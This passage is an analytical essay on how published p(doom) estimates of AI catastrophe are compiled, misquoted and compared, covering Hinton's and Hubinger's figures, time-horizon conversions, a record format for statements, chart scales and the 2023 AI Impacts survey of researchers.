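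The distinction matters when a compiler lists people's figures together. Suppose three researchers, reasoning independently, arrive at 50%, 5% and 5%, an average of 20%. If the first defers to the other two and reports 20%, while they report their own impressions, the average of the listed figures falls to 10%. That average counts the two sceptics' views twice, once in their own rows and once in the first researcher's figure. If all three deferred to one another equally, the list would show 20% three times, and their reasoning would seem to agree.

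Independent impressions are better for a list that compares people's reasoning, while all-things-considered estimates are better for a list of what people would act on. Compilers can rarely choose between the two. Hinton is the only person in Wikipedia's table with both figures, and his row labels them. For nearly everyone else, the accurate label is "not stated".

"All-things-considered" can mean different things. Christiano used the phrase for his 2026 figures without defining it. In the discussion under his 2023 post, it meant that the figures accounted for people's efforts to prevent a disaster, which is different from accounting for their opinions.

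Other writers have kept only half of Hinton's 2024 answer. *Sources for "You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are"*, an unsigned sheet of quotations, includes the sentence with "more than 50%" but leaves out the 10–20%. Axios's report on the panic of September 2026 gave only the 10–20% and described it as the chance that AI causes human extinction. In a broadcast interview that Fortune covered, Hinton used the same range for AI systems getting much smarter than people and taking control, and he called it a "wild guess" there too. He may well have used the range for extinction on another occasion, but readers can't tell from the number alone.

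Hinton spoke to the BBC in September 2026, and three reports of what he said differ. According to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, from the International Business Times, he said on *Newsnight* that it "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" to put the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at 10%, and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Semafor reported that he called a 10% risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", but left out the ten-year period. Harford also used "not unreasonable", but applied it simply to a p(doom) of 10%, and quoted him as saying that nobody really knows "how to give a sensible estimate".

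The differences in wording are small, and some may come from Hinton repeating himself. Omitting the ten-year limit is more serious, since a 10% risk over ten years and a 10% risk over all time are different claims. A compiler who wants to quote the remark has to go to the recording. The remark should also be labeled separately, because Hinton seems to have been commenting on a figure that Evan Hubinger had posted shortly before. Agreeing that a number isn't unreasonable commits a person to less than proposing it does, and Hinton might have said the same of 5% or 20%.

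### Remarks without a number

Wikipedia lists Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis at ">0%", though neither gave a number. The footnotes quote what they said. Altman called the risk "Big enough to take seriously" about 25 minutes into a video interview from October 2025, and Hassabis called it "Worth researching really carefully" nearly 39 minutes into one from February 2024.

Recording these remarks as ">0%" makes them fit the column but loses most of their content, because that bound rules out almost nothing. Other people then copy the entry. Shendruk's five-row table lists Altman at ">0%" with no footnote, so readers see only the editors' symbol instead of his actual opinion. "No figure given", followed by his own words, would take up hardly more room and tell readers more.

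Comparisons cause similar problems. Grady Booch is listed at "c. 0%" because he joked that doom was about as likely as "all the oxygen in my room spontaneously moving to a corner" and suffocating him. Yann LeCun, according to his footnote, called it less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. Both men were dismissing the idea, and their comparisons show this more clearly than the numbers do.

Sizzltek's copy of Wikipedia's table lists Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, at 0%, with a footnote explaining that he doesn't consider human extinction necessarily bad. His 0% therefore reflects his values, and he could give the same answer even if he thought extinction quite likely. Wikipedia's editors have since removed the row.

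Some of this looseness comes from the settings in which people give their figures. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, complains that many people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) numbers "a bit like baseball cards". A number given at the end of a podcast may be sincere, but a compiler should mark it as offhand so that readers don't give it the same weight as a figure backed by ten pages of argument.

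### What happened to Hubinger's post

On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger replied on X to Jacob Coxon's resignation post, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that present models posed little risk and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Although the post was very clear, public, short and easy to link to, within weeks writers had changed the deadline, the number and the speaker.

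Shendruk quoted the post exactly, with a link, but a few lines later restated it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, used "within the next decade" in the article and "this decade" in the summary above it. Both probably mixed up Hubinger with Coxon, who had written, without giving a percentage, that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger's percentage had a longer deadline.

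The change makes the claim much stronger. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years from September 2026, only a little over 4 percentage points of it would fall by the end of 2030. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 would grow to about 22% over the full ten years if it continued at the same rate. Hubinger probably wouldn't spread the risk evenly, because the risk depends on when superintelligence arrives, but he didn't say that all of it falls by the end of 2030.

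L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Canada, attributed the estimate to Coxon, saying he was convinced of it, and gave it as 10% instead of more than 10%. Scribner was less specific, writing that "AI researchers" had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. Like Altman's ">0%", this is accurate, but it omits that the researcher had put the chance above 10%.

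Hubinger's post is ambiguous in one respect. The "it" in his second sentence could refer to AI killing everyone or to AI becoming able to, which is a lower bar. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site that republished the BBC's report, reported that he warned of a greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans", which taken literally is the second reading. Most people, including Wikipedia's editors, have taken him to mean that extinction happens. That is surely the natural reading, but it is an interpretation, so a careful compiler would keep his sentence next to the number. Wikipedia's row is otherwise one of the better ones. It has the bound, the right date and a footnote with the time horizon, though it cites a CNBC report instead of the post.

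### A record for each statement

All of these errors are easy to avoid if the compiler first writes a full record for each statement and then makes the public table from the records. Eight fields are enough. *Exact words* holds the quotation and the question, if there was one, because Legg's answer makes little sense without it. *Date said* is the day the person spoke or wrote, and *date checked* is the day someone last compared the record with the source. *Outcome*, *time horizon* and *condition* describe what the percentage refers to in the speaker's terms, and the compiler writes "not stated" for anything the speaker didn't specify. *Kind of figure* records whether the speaker gave a single estimate, a range, a bound, agreement with someone else's number or no number, and whether it is an independent impression or an all-things-considered view. *Link* leads to the original, or to the closest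 source the compiler has opened.

Here are the records for Legg and Hubinger. The checking dates are the retrieval dates in Wikipedia's citations.

| Field | Shane Legg | Evan Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this." | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" ("it" refers to AI killing all humans) |
| Date said | 17 May 2011 | 8 September 2026 |
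| Date checked | 23 May 2025 | 15 October 2026 |
| Outcome | Human extinction | Human extinction |
| Time horizon | Within a year of something like human-level AI | Ten years, to September 2036 |
| Condition | "Badly done AI", in the question; Legg didn't say whether he accepted it | Not stated |
| Kind of figure | No settled estimate; two numbers to illustrate his uncertainty; independent or all-things-considered not stated | Lower bound; his personal view, but whether it allows for other people's opinions is not stated |
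| Link | The original question-and-answer post | CNBC's report of 9 September 2026; replace with the post on X |

The public table can then be short. Legg's row would read "no estimate (2011)", and Hubinger's would read "over 10%, extinction by 2036 (2026)".

When someone gives a new figure, the compiler should add a record and leave the old one in place. Wikipedia's footnote for Dan Hendrycks, which gives his estimate from two years earlier as about 20%, is far more informative than his current ">80%" alone. Vitalik Buterin moved from about 10% to 12% and Zvi Mowshowitz from 60% to 70% between the 2025 copy of the table and the current one, but neither row shows the change. It is also worth saving a copy of the source, as Wikipedia's editors did with Max Tegmark's post on X, because people delete posts.

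Some details will still be missing, and the compiler can ask the speaker for them. People may also supply them unprompted. On 9 September 2026, the engineer who goes by 15 posted a p(doom) of under 1% without defining it. The next day, 15 explained in another post that this was the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and that it was so low because people would always find ways to intervene.

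## Sorting the entries by the question they answer

The second post from 15 included an outcome, a deadline and an assumption about how people would behave. Readers need all three to compare the "under 1%" with anyone else's figure, because two p(doom) estimates answer the same question only if they match on outcome, time horizon and condition. If they don't match, comparing the percentages doesn't reliably show whether the people who gave them disagree.

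Wikipedia's table lists three people at exactly 50%. Paul Christiano's figure is the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Geoffrey Irving's is conditional on someone creating superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and has no deadline. Emad Mostaque's is the chance that AI systems more capable than humans wipe everyone out over "an undefined time period". Because the three estimates answer different questions, readers can't tell from them which man is the most worried.

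*Stop talking about p(doom)*, a LessWrong post by Isaac King (2024), lists some of the questions that people answer when they give a p(doom). They include how likely AI is to kill us within 5 to 10 years, how likely it is to do so within 80 to 200 years, and how likely we are to die soon after someone builds either superintelligence or *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most mental work. King thought there were about ten more. People disagree about each question for different reasons. Someone who believes that today's language models will never become AGI will give a low figure for the next ten years, but may fully agree that superintelligence would be lethal.

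King also argued that the term has become a sign of group membership. People who worry about AI celebrate when someone in power uses it, and their opponents respond with the label "doomer". King wrote that some people state a high p(doom) to show that they belong or to start a conversation. Yudkowsky has made the same complaint, comparing the number's social role to that of "some sort of weird astrological sign".

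King called the post "complete speculation" based on a lot of arguing on Twitter. Wikipedia's three 50% rows are enough to support the complaint about ambiguity. The claim about badges is harder to check, since a number that someone adopted to fit in looks the same as one they worked out. If a speaker can name the outcome and the deadline when asked, that is some evidence that they meant the number as an estimate.

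### Outcome

Extinction is the narrowest outcome on the lists. In a *takeover*, AI systems seize control, whether or not anyone dies. *Permanent disempowerment* means that people survive but permanently lose the power to decide their own future, either in a takeover or by gradually handing decisions to machines. "Catastrophe" can mean any of these, or a war or pandemic that AI helped cause and that civilisation later recovers from.

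Some of these outcomes include others. Every extinction is a catastrophe, so a consistent person's figure for catastrophe can't be lower than their figure for extinction. Takeover and extinction only overlap, because AI could take over and leave people alive, and people could wipe themselves out in a war without any AI taking over. The gap between a person's takeover and extinction figures can be large and depends on what they expect to happen, so there is no formula for converting one into the other. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* charts Christiano's estimates, which run from 20% for the death of most humans to 46% for an irreversibly bad future.

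Interviewers sometimes ask about unusual outcomes. The website for If Anyone Builds It includes Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, among its experts' comments on catastrophe. An interviewer asked her for the probability "of Victoria Krakovna dying from AI before 2100", and she said about 20%. Her answer covers only her own death, so it could differ from her estimate for human extinction. She could die in an accident caused by AI while everyone else lived, or die of old age in 2070, before an extinction in 2090. A table would not distinguish her 20% from Yoshua Bengio's.

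Some people also count dangers unrelated to AI in their estimates. When a commenter asked about this, King conceded that someone could have a high p(doom) because of bioterrorism and that another person could mistake it for a fear of AI.

A chart by Globaia, a group that makes data visualisations, already sorts estimates by outcome. The shape of each marker shows which of four questions a person answered: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate us, whether we will lose control of it, or whether things will go very badly. Globaia also removed every figure it could not trace to the speaker's own words, so several prominent people appear without a number. Dario Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly" fits the vaguest category, but a single-column list puts it next to other people's estimates for extinction.

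### Low extinction, high disempowerment

One commenter on King's post invented a conversation between Alice and Bob. Both think AI will very probably take power away from people permanently, and neither is much worried that it will kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of power as doom, so she says 90%. Bob counts only extinction, so he says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge, when he thinks there is a 95% chance that they won't and considers that acceptable.

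The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of *existential risk* covers both extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* similarly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Suppose that AI systems leave people the Solar System and take the roughly four billion other galaxies within reach. Many people would not call that doom, especially if life on Earth were pleasant, but it could easily be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

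So a low p(doom) doesn't imply a low estimate of existential catastrophe. Someone might put 5% on extinction, 15% on other outcomes they would call doom, and 70% on a comfortable life in a future that belongs to AI. Their p(doom) is 20%, but their probability of existential catastrophe, which includes all three, is 90%. Their audience will probably take the 20% to mean that things are 80% likely to turn out well. Conversely, a campaigner who says 95% may be counting every kind of disempowerment and may think extinction is at most 50% likely.

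For example, Benjamin Mann's row in Wikipedia's table contains only "0–10%", the probability of existential risk he gave in a podcast interview in July 2025. If he meant extinction, that is an ordinary figure. If he meant existential risk in Bostrom's sense, he was also saying that humanity would very probably keep control of its future, which is an unusually confident claim.

People who expect AI either to serve us or to kill us think an AI that took over the universe but left humans alone would be an unlikely coincidence, so for them the figures for extinction and existential catastrophe are nearly the same. They may be right about the future, but a compiler can't assume that every speaker agrees with them. In one small, informal online poll of effective altruists, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

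The practical solution is to record separate figures for extinction and permanent disempowerment, and to write "not stated" for whichever is missing. A compiler needs only one figure if that figure is extreme enough. If someone puts extinction at 95%, disempowerment without extinction can be at most 5%, and if someone puts existential catastrophe at 1%, neither outcome can exceed 1%.

### Time horizon

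Time horizons can sometimes be converted. Suppose the risk is the same every year and call it r. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − r, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − r)ⁿ, and so:

P(catastrophe within n years) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If the yearly risk r is constant, a 10% risk over ten years means that (1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.9, so r is about 1.05%. At that rate, the chance of surviving a century, or ten such decades, is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the risk over the century is about 65%. A 10% risk over a century works out at about 0.1% a year and about 1% in the first decade.

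In Wikipedia's table, Ord's 10% covers a century and Evan Hubinger's ">10%" covers a decade, so the two estimates are further apart than they look. At a constant yearly risk, Hubinger's figure implies more than 65% over a century, and Ord's implies about 1% over the first decade. On the same assumption, another entry's "under 1%" by 2100 becomes less than 0.14% per decade. That is more than 70 times lower than Hubinger's figure, though the two look only about ten times apart in the table.

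Globaia's chart does this kind of conversion for a different purpose, to compare p(doom) estimates with the safety limits that society sets for other technologies. Most of those limits are yearly or per-use rates, so a p(doom) has to be on the same scale to be comparable.

The formula suits dangers like asteroid impacts, where next year is about as risky as this year. The risk from AI probably changes over time. If most of the danger comes when someone first builds superintelligence, a person could put the risk at 10% over the next ten years and only 15% over the next hundred, because humanity would be fairly safe once it had survived the transition. Someone who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away could give 10% for the century and almost nothing for the first decade. Christiano's 2026 estimates imply a rising risk. At a constant rate, his 4% for the next year would give 11.5% over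 three years, but he said 15%, which implies about 6% in each of the second and third years.

The formula also doesn't work for estimates with no deadline. King reported that Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) for the chance that AI *ever* kills us. Any constant yearly risk, however small, adds up to nearly 100% over enough time, so a person who says "10%, ever" must think the yearly risk will fall.

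Estimates close to 100% cause a different problem, because they are hard to convert to shorter periods. Roman Yampolskiy's two figures, 99.9% and 99.999999% within a hundred years, are almost the same over that period. But if the risk is constant, the lower figure implies a 50% risk in the first decade and the higher one implies 84%. We can't infer Yampolskiy's view of the next decade from these figures, because the result depends on decimals that he probably didn't intend so precisely.

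However the risk changes over time, the chance that something happens can't go down as the period gets longer. If Fridman's 10% does mean "ever", his estimate for extinction within ten years can be at most 10%, and Hubinger's is higher. A compiler can use this rule for any two people who give different horizons for the same outcome, although it often won't settle who is more worried.

### Condition

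A condition is whatever the speaker takes for granted. Irving's 50% takes it for granted that someone creates superintelligence, so it tells readers nothing about how likely that is. Hubinger stated no condition. To compare the two, a compiler would have to know how likely Irving thinks superintelligence is, and then use:

P(doom by T) ≈ P(advanced AI by T) × P(doom given advanced AI by T)

Two people can agree about how dangerous advanced AI would be and still give different p(doom) estimates because they disagree about when it will arrive. Suppose both think doom is 50% likely if advanced AI arrives. If one puts the chance of its arriving by a given deadline at 20%, their overall p(doom) is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If the other puts it at 80%, their p(doom) is 40%.

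Two people can also disagree while giving the same overall figure. Someone who is certain that advanced AI is coming and thinks it 90% likely to go well has a p(doom) of 10%. So does someone who gives it a 20% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of killing us if it does. If both learned that a company was close to building such a system, the first person's estimate would stay about the same and the second person's would rise towards 50%.

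The formula is approximate because it ignores catastrophes that happen without advanced AI. The exact version adds P(no advanced AI by T) × P(doom given no advanced AI by T). The added term matters for definitions like PauseAI's, which include a cyberattack that leads to social collapse. If the chance of advanced AI by T is 20%, and the risk of doom is 50% with it and 5% without it, the total is 10% + 4%, or 14%.

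The deadlines also have to match. AI that arrives in 2099 might cause a catastrophe in 2103, which an estimate of the risk by 2100 should leave out. Both parts of the calculation must also refer to the same kind of AI. Holden Karnofsky's range was for powerful AI that arrives very soon, in a world much like today's. Multiplying it by the chance of powerful AI by 2100 would treat a system from 2080 as being as dangerous as one from next year, although people would have had half a century to prepare.

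### Bengio's 20%

Even when a speaker explains an estimate, part of the calculation can be missing, as it is with Bengio's. His two reported inputs are a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI or its users would attack humanity. These multiply to more than 25%, which is higher than his estimate, so something else must have lowered it.

ABC News wrote that Bengio had used "several inputs, including" these two, so there was probably at least one more. If a single further factor brought the product down to 20%, it was below 0.8, since his second probability was above 50% and 0.25 × 0.8 is 20%. If the second probability was 70%, for example, the product would be 35% and the further factor about 0.57.

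The most likely reason for the lower figure is that an attack on humanity might fail, because people could detect it, defend themselves or limit the damage. Bengio may also have lowered the figure because other researchers were less worried, or he may have rounded it, since he said "around, like, 20 per cent". The published account doesn't make clear which explanation is right.

The time horizon is also uncertain. The 50% is for human-level AI within ten years, so the 20% might also cover ten years, but nobody reported a deadline for it. If Bengio meant 20% with no deadline, the gap is larger, because AI that arrived after 2033 would add to the risk and the missing factor would have to be even smaller. A careful entry would read "20%, catastrophe; horizon and condition not stated", followed by the two inputs.

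### What people do in response

Nearly every p(doom) includes a guess about how people will respond to the danger. The speaker may assume that governments and companies will carry on as they are, that they will act in time, or that they will do whatever the speaker thinks most likely. 15's estimate explicitly allows for people intervening, but most others don't mention the possibility.

In the thread quoted in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Yudkowsky's top objection to the term is that people should instead want "action-conditional doom", meaning the probability of doom given a particular course of action. He also pointed out that people with the same number can have very different views of how the world works.

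The website for If Anyone Builds It, his book with Soares, makes a similar objection in a footnote. It describes a single probability as "defeatist" and prefers several, each of which assumes a different response by society. Someone may have a high p(doom) because they think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it can but won't. The difference is easy to see with invented numbers for two people who both think there is only a 10% chance that governments will agree to halt AI development:

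| | Doom if governments halt AI | Doom if they don't | Overall p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks a halt would barely help | 71% | 81% | 80% |
| Thinks a halt would nearly solve it | 8% | 88% | 80% |

A list would show both people at 80%. One believes a halt would reduce the risk by 10 points and the other by 80 points, so only the second has a strong reason to campaign for a halt.

The footnote also warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy. If most worried people think a catastrophe is preventable, but everyone assumes those people think it is inevitable, people may stop trying to prevent it. The website gives no evidence that this has happened. The reaction to Hubinger's post in September 2026 was more alarm than resignation, though one episode doesn't prove much.

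Michael Nielsen, a researcher outside that circle who takes the risk from superintelligence seriously, reached a similar conclusion in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He called the idea of a probability of doom "badly misleading" because the outcome depends on choices that people can still make, some of which would make doom almost inevitable and others extremely unlikely. He became frustrated after routinely hearing people at AI companies use the phrase fatalistically, as if their own decisions had no effect. He thought its main use was as marketing, since a respected person's high or low figure may make others wonder why.

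Nielsen's complaint has more force for some speakers than for others. People can reasonably assign a probability to something that depends on human choices, as they do when they forecast elections. A voter making such a forecast can allow for their own vote, which will hardly change the result. A podcast host's p(doom) is much like that voter's forecast, but the head of an AI company is more like a candidate. When Amodei puts the chance of disaster at 25%, he is partly predicting what his own company and its competitors will do. His figure would be more useful if he also gave the risk for each of the main choices open to him.

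Yudkowsky suggested replacing p(doom) with the question of what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. One commenter on the LessWrong post asked whose policy he meant, since a UN treaty, a US regulation and a decision by the leading laboratories are very different. Others objected that policies reduce risk by degrees, so the question needs a target level of risk, such as 10% or 1%. Another thought it was perfectly reasonable to ask for someone's probability of AI takeover, but found it most useful to estimate the risk separately for different facts about AI and different safety plans.

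The LessWrong user who posted Yudkowsky's thread proposed a simpler split, with one figure for doom if people build superintelligence soon using present techniques and another for doom all things considered. A commenter replied that people won't build superintelligence with present techniques, so the conditional figure could greatly overstate the real risk, and that others would keep quoting it as a prediction. This could easily happen with the 50% in Irving's row, because his condition is in a footnote.

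### Ten entries in a grid

Wikipedia's notes contain little of the information needed for sorting. In the copy of 29 November 2026, 26 of the 39 rows have no explanatory note. Only four have a time horizon: 15 (by 2100), Christiano (within ten years of powerful AI), Hubinger (within ten years of 2026) and Yampolskiy (within a hundred years). Bengio's note mentions a decade, but only for one of his inputs. Three rows, those of Christiano, Irving and Karnofsky, have a condition. Only Christiano's note covers outcome, horizon and condition.

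The grid below sorts ten of the entries, with percentages from Wikipedia's table. The grid uses the original statements where the notes are incomplete. For Shane Legg and Ord, those statements give the time horizons missing from their rows.

| Outcome | Within ten years | Within about a century | Soon after powerful AI arrives | If powerful AI arrives, no deadline | No deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
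| Extinction | Hubinger >10% | 15 <1%; Yampolskiy 99.9%–99.999999% | Legg 5–50% | | Mostaque 50% |
| AI takeover | | | | Karnofsky 10–90% | |
| Permanent loss of humanity's prospects | | Ord 10% | Christiano 50% | | |
| Catastrophe, or not stated | | | | Irving 50% | Bengio 20% |

The ten entries occupy nine cells, and only 15 and Yampolskiy share one. Their deadlines differ by about 25 years, but that is trivial beside the gap between their estimates, one under 1% and the other over 99.9%. The two really disagree about the same question, which few other pairs of rows in the table do.

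Some of the placements are debatable. Wikipedia's source for Ord is a news article with "human extinction this century" in its headline, but Ord's own definition is broader, so he belongs in the third row. Mostaque's statement mentions AI systems more capable than humans, which a compiler could read as a condition and so move him one column to the left. Legg's estimate is for extinction within one year of human-level AI, while Christiano's estimate in the same column covers ten years, so the two would not quite match even if they described the same outcome. Karnofsky's range isn't his own estimate, so a strict compiler would remove him.

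A compiler could fill more cells by converting estimates to other time horizons or conditions, but only by assuming things the speakers never said. Leaving those cells empty is safer and shows which figures to ask people for next. The medians and means of the whole table, such as the 20% median calculated earlier, combine answers from all these cells, so they aren't anyone's estimate of a particular event.

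### Asking several questions at once

Sorting would be unnecessary if everyone answered the same questions. Rob Bensinger, who has worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has tried to arrange this more than once. In 2021 he sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Both were about the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, in one case because humanity hadn't done enough technical AI safety research, and in the other because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

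This specified the outcome and separated two causes, but it set no deadline. Someone who feared that a dictator would use an obedient AI to seize the world could also have given a low answer to the question about AI systems disobeying.

In 2023 Bensinger published "AI Views Snapshots", a chart where people could mark their positions on separate claims about AI. He thought online arguments had become tribal, and that concrete claims and probabilities would improve them. He encouraged people on Twitter to post their completed charts, and another user made a web version. Bensinger acknowledged that he had left out many important questions. The LessWrong user who wanted to split p(doom) in two thought the chart was too complex to track opinion regularly, though it might work as a one-off survey.

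A compiler who writes to people for their estimates could settle for three questions:

- What is the chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2050?
- If they do, what is the chance that humans are extinct within ten years of its arrival?
- If they do, what is the chance that people are still alive ten years later but have permanently lost control of their future?

Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2050 and, if it arrives by then, a 10% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of permanent loss of control. The last two outcomes can't both happen, so the compiler can add their probabilities to get 40%. Multiplying by the 60% chance of superintelligence gives a 6% chance of superintelligence followed by extinction, and a 24% chance of superintelligence followed by either outcome. Depending on the question, a p(doom) list could accurately show this person at 6%, 10%,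 24% or 40%.

The answers would still depend on what people do. A compiler could ask the last two questions again on the assumption that governments enforce a slowdown, which would show whether the person thinks a catastrophe is preventable. That makes five questions. Many public figures would probably answer only one or two, and the compiler should leave the other cells blank.

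## Showing the spread and checking it against surveys

Readers see how a p(doom) list is arranged before they read its footnotes, and a ranking draws their attention to the highest and lowest estimates. PauseAI ranks people in a single list, from Roman Yampolskiy and Eliezer Yudkowsky at the top down to Yann LeCun, and places physical dangers among them. Ten pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette rank between Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks, a gunshot wound to the chest between Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander, and a single pull of the trigger between Dario Amodei and Lina Khan. Near the bottom are a year of weekly BASE jumps (parachuting from cliffs or buildings) and the yearly risk of a shark attack.

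The comparisons help people who have little feel for percentages. One pull on a six-chamber revolver with one round loaded kills with probability 1/6, or about 17%. If the player spins the cylinder before each pull, ten pulls kill with probability 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. But the physical dangers, unlike a p(doom), have a simple mechanism or a record of deaths behind them, and each covers a set period or event. The shark row is a risk per year and LeCun's estimate has no time limit, so ranking one above the other means little.

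Ranking also reduces each range to a single number. PauseAI seems to have ranked Jan Leike, whose range is 10–90%, by his midpoint, since he sits between Emad Mostaque and Paul Christiano, who are both at 50%. Amodei's usual range of 10–25% includes the 17% risk of one trigger pull in Russian roulette. He ranks just above that risk if PauseAI uses his midpoint of 17.5%, but would rank below it if PauseAI used the low end.

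Four of the rows in PauseAI's list, which is followed by an appeal to join the group, are survey averages. One covers more than a thousand machine learning researchers but looks just like Scott Alexander's row. PauseAI ranked those researchers by their mean, which puts them between Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin, and gave their much lower medians only in a note. Another row, for 44 AI safety researchers in 2021, appears to come from Rob Bensinger's poll, which wasn't specifically about extinction. A third covers AI engineers, and PauseAI itself warns that the survey's method may be flawed.

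### Grouping people by their reasons

Simon Fraser University's chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* instead sorts people by whether they think control from outside the AI system is enough to keep it safe. The four groups are "tractable" (outside control is enough), "serious" (people can solve the problem with effort), "severe" (outside control is inadequate) and "near-certain" ("alignment unsolvable" in the chart's key). The chart accompanies the book *Artificial Intelligence and Human Extinction Risk*, by William Leiss and Richard Smith.

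Two people with the same percentage can therefore be in different groups, which is useful because their reasons determine what would change their minds. But the compiler has to know those reasons, and can only guess them for someone who gave a number at the end of a podcast without explaining it. The group names also run from mild to extreme, so readers may still use the chart to rank people by how worried they are.

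A dot marks people with a conflict of interest. The chart's key defines them as anyone who "builds or funds" AI systems, but the note underneath covers only people who lead or co-founded companies that build them. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, fits the first definition but not the second, as does an investor in AI companies. According to the note, the flag is an observation about "professional constraints", not an accusation of dishonesty. A compiler who copies the idea should choose one definition and consider flagging campaigners and authors too, since they also have something to promote.

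### Choosing a scale

The Simon Fraser chart has a linear scale, on which equal distances represent equal numbers of percentage points. On such a chart 10 centimetres wide, each percentage point takes up one millimetre. Estimates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.5% would all fall within half a millimetre of the left edge and look like one dot, even though the highest is 50 times the lowest.

On a *logarithmic* scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios. If the same 10 centimetres run from 0.01% to 100%, each tenfold increase takes up 2.5 centimetres, so that is the distance between 0.01% and 0.1%. High estimates are now crowded together instead. An estimate of 90% is only about a millimetre from one of 99.9%, although the first implies a one-in-ten chance of survival and the second one in a thousand. A logarithmic scale also cannot show 0%, because repeated tenfold decreases never reach it.

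The choice of scale changes how people describe the same data. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* discusses a 2022 chart of experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100. The estimates ran from 0.1% to 100% and were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, which makes it look as if the experts share no view. If the spread were exactly even, a third of the experts would be between 0.1% and 1%, a third between 1% and 10%, and a third above 10%. On a linear scale, two-thirds of them would fall in the first tenth of the chart, and readers would probably conclude that most experts think the risk is small.

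The median of such a spread would be about 3%, halfway along the logarithmic scale. Its mean would be (100 − 0.1) ÷ ln 1000, or about 14%, because the high estimates contribute most of the total. This kind of disagreement produces medians of a few per cent and means in the teens, as in the surveys below.

A third scale treats both ends alike by plotting *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, on a logarithmic scale. This puts 1% (odds of 1 to 99) as far to the left of 50% as 99% (99 to 1) is to the right. But few general readers are used to this scale, and one extreme entry can squeeze the other estimates together. To fit Yampolskiy's 99.999999% and its mirror image at the low end, the scale would have to cover 16 tenfold steps, and all the estimates between 5% and 95% would share about a sixth of the width.

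For most lists, the best choice is a linear chart with the stretch below 5% drawn again underneath at a larger size. Readers can then see both how far apart the sceptics' estimates are and how small they are. One of Hanania's commenters thought that 2% and 17% call for much the same response, cutting the risk by several factors of ten. Readers who agree will not care much how far apart the estimates are.

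### Ranges, bounds and missing values

A dot implies a single settled estimate, which many of the people listed never gave. Using a different mark for each kind of statement avoids this, and the compiler can use the "kind of figure" field in their records to choose the mark.

| What the person gave | How to draw it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One figure | A dot | Mostaque, 50% |
| Their own range | A bar with no dot in the middle | Amodei, 10–25% |
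| A bound | An arrow from the bound across all the values it allows | Hubinger, over 10% |
| Separate figures for their own reasoning and their overall view | Two marks on one line, each with a label | Hinton, over 50% and 10–20% |
| Numbers that aren't their own estimate | No mark; their words beside the name | Karnofsky, 10–90% |
| No number | No mark; their words beside the name | Altman, "Big enough to take seriously" |
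| Zero | A dot at the edge of a linear chart; a separate column on a logarithmic one | Andreessen, 0% |

Each arrow covers the range of values that a bound allows. The arrow for Hendrycks' ">80%" covers a fifth of the chart, and the one for Hubinger's ">10%" covers nine-tenths. An arrow for ">0%" would cover the whole chart, so it is better left out.

Survey results need their own panel, with a bar for the middle half of the answers and a line at the median. This shows how much respondents disagreed and keeps a survey of a thousand people from looking like one person's estimate.

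### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known survey, by AI Impacts, is reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before at five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. Every question about extinction covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of three wordings.

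| What would cause it | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances" | Within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The middle row is a reason to be wary of treating these figures as measurements. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could end humanity, so it can't be a more likely cause than all the ways combined. Yet the people who read the narrower question gave a median twice as high. The same happened in 2022, with medians of 5% and 10%, so it is unlikely to be chance. Each person saw only one wording, so nobody contradicted themselves. The narrower question probably drew higher answers because naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to imagine.

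With the 100-year deadline, the mean was less than two percentage points lower and the median was still 5%. Either most respondents expect nearly all of the danger to come within 100 years, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

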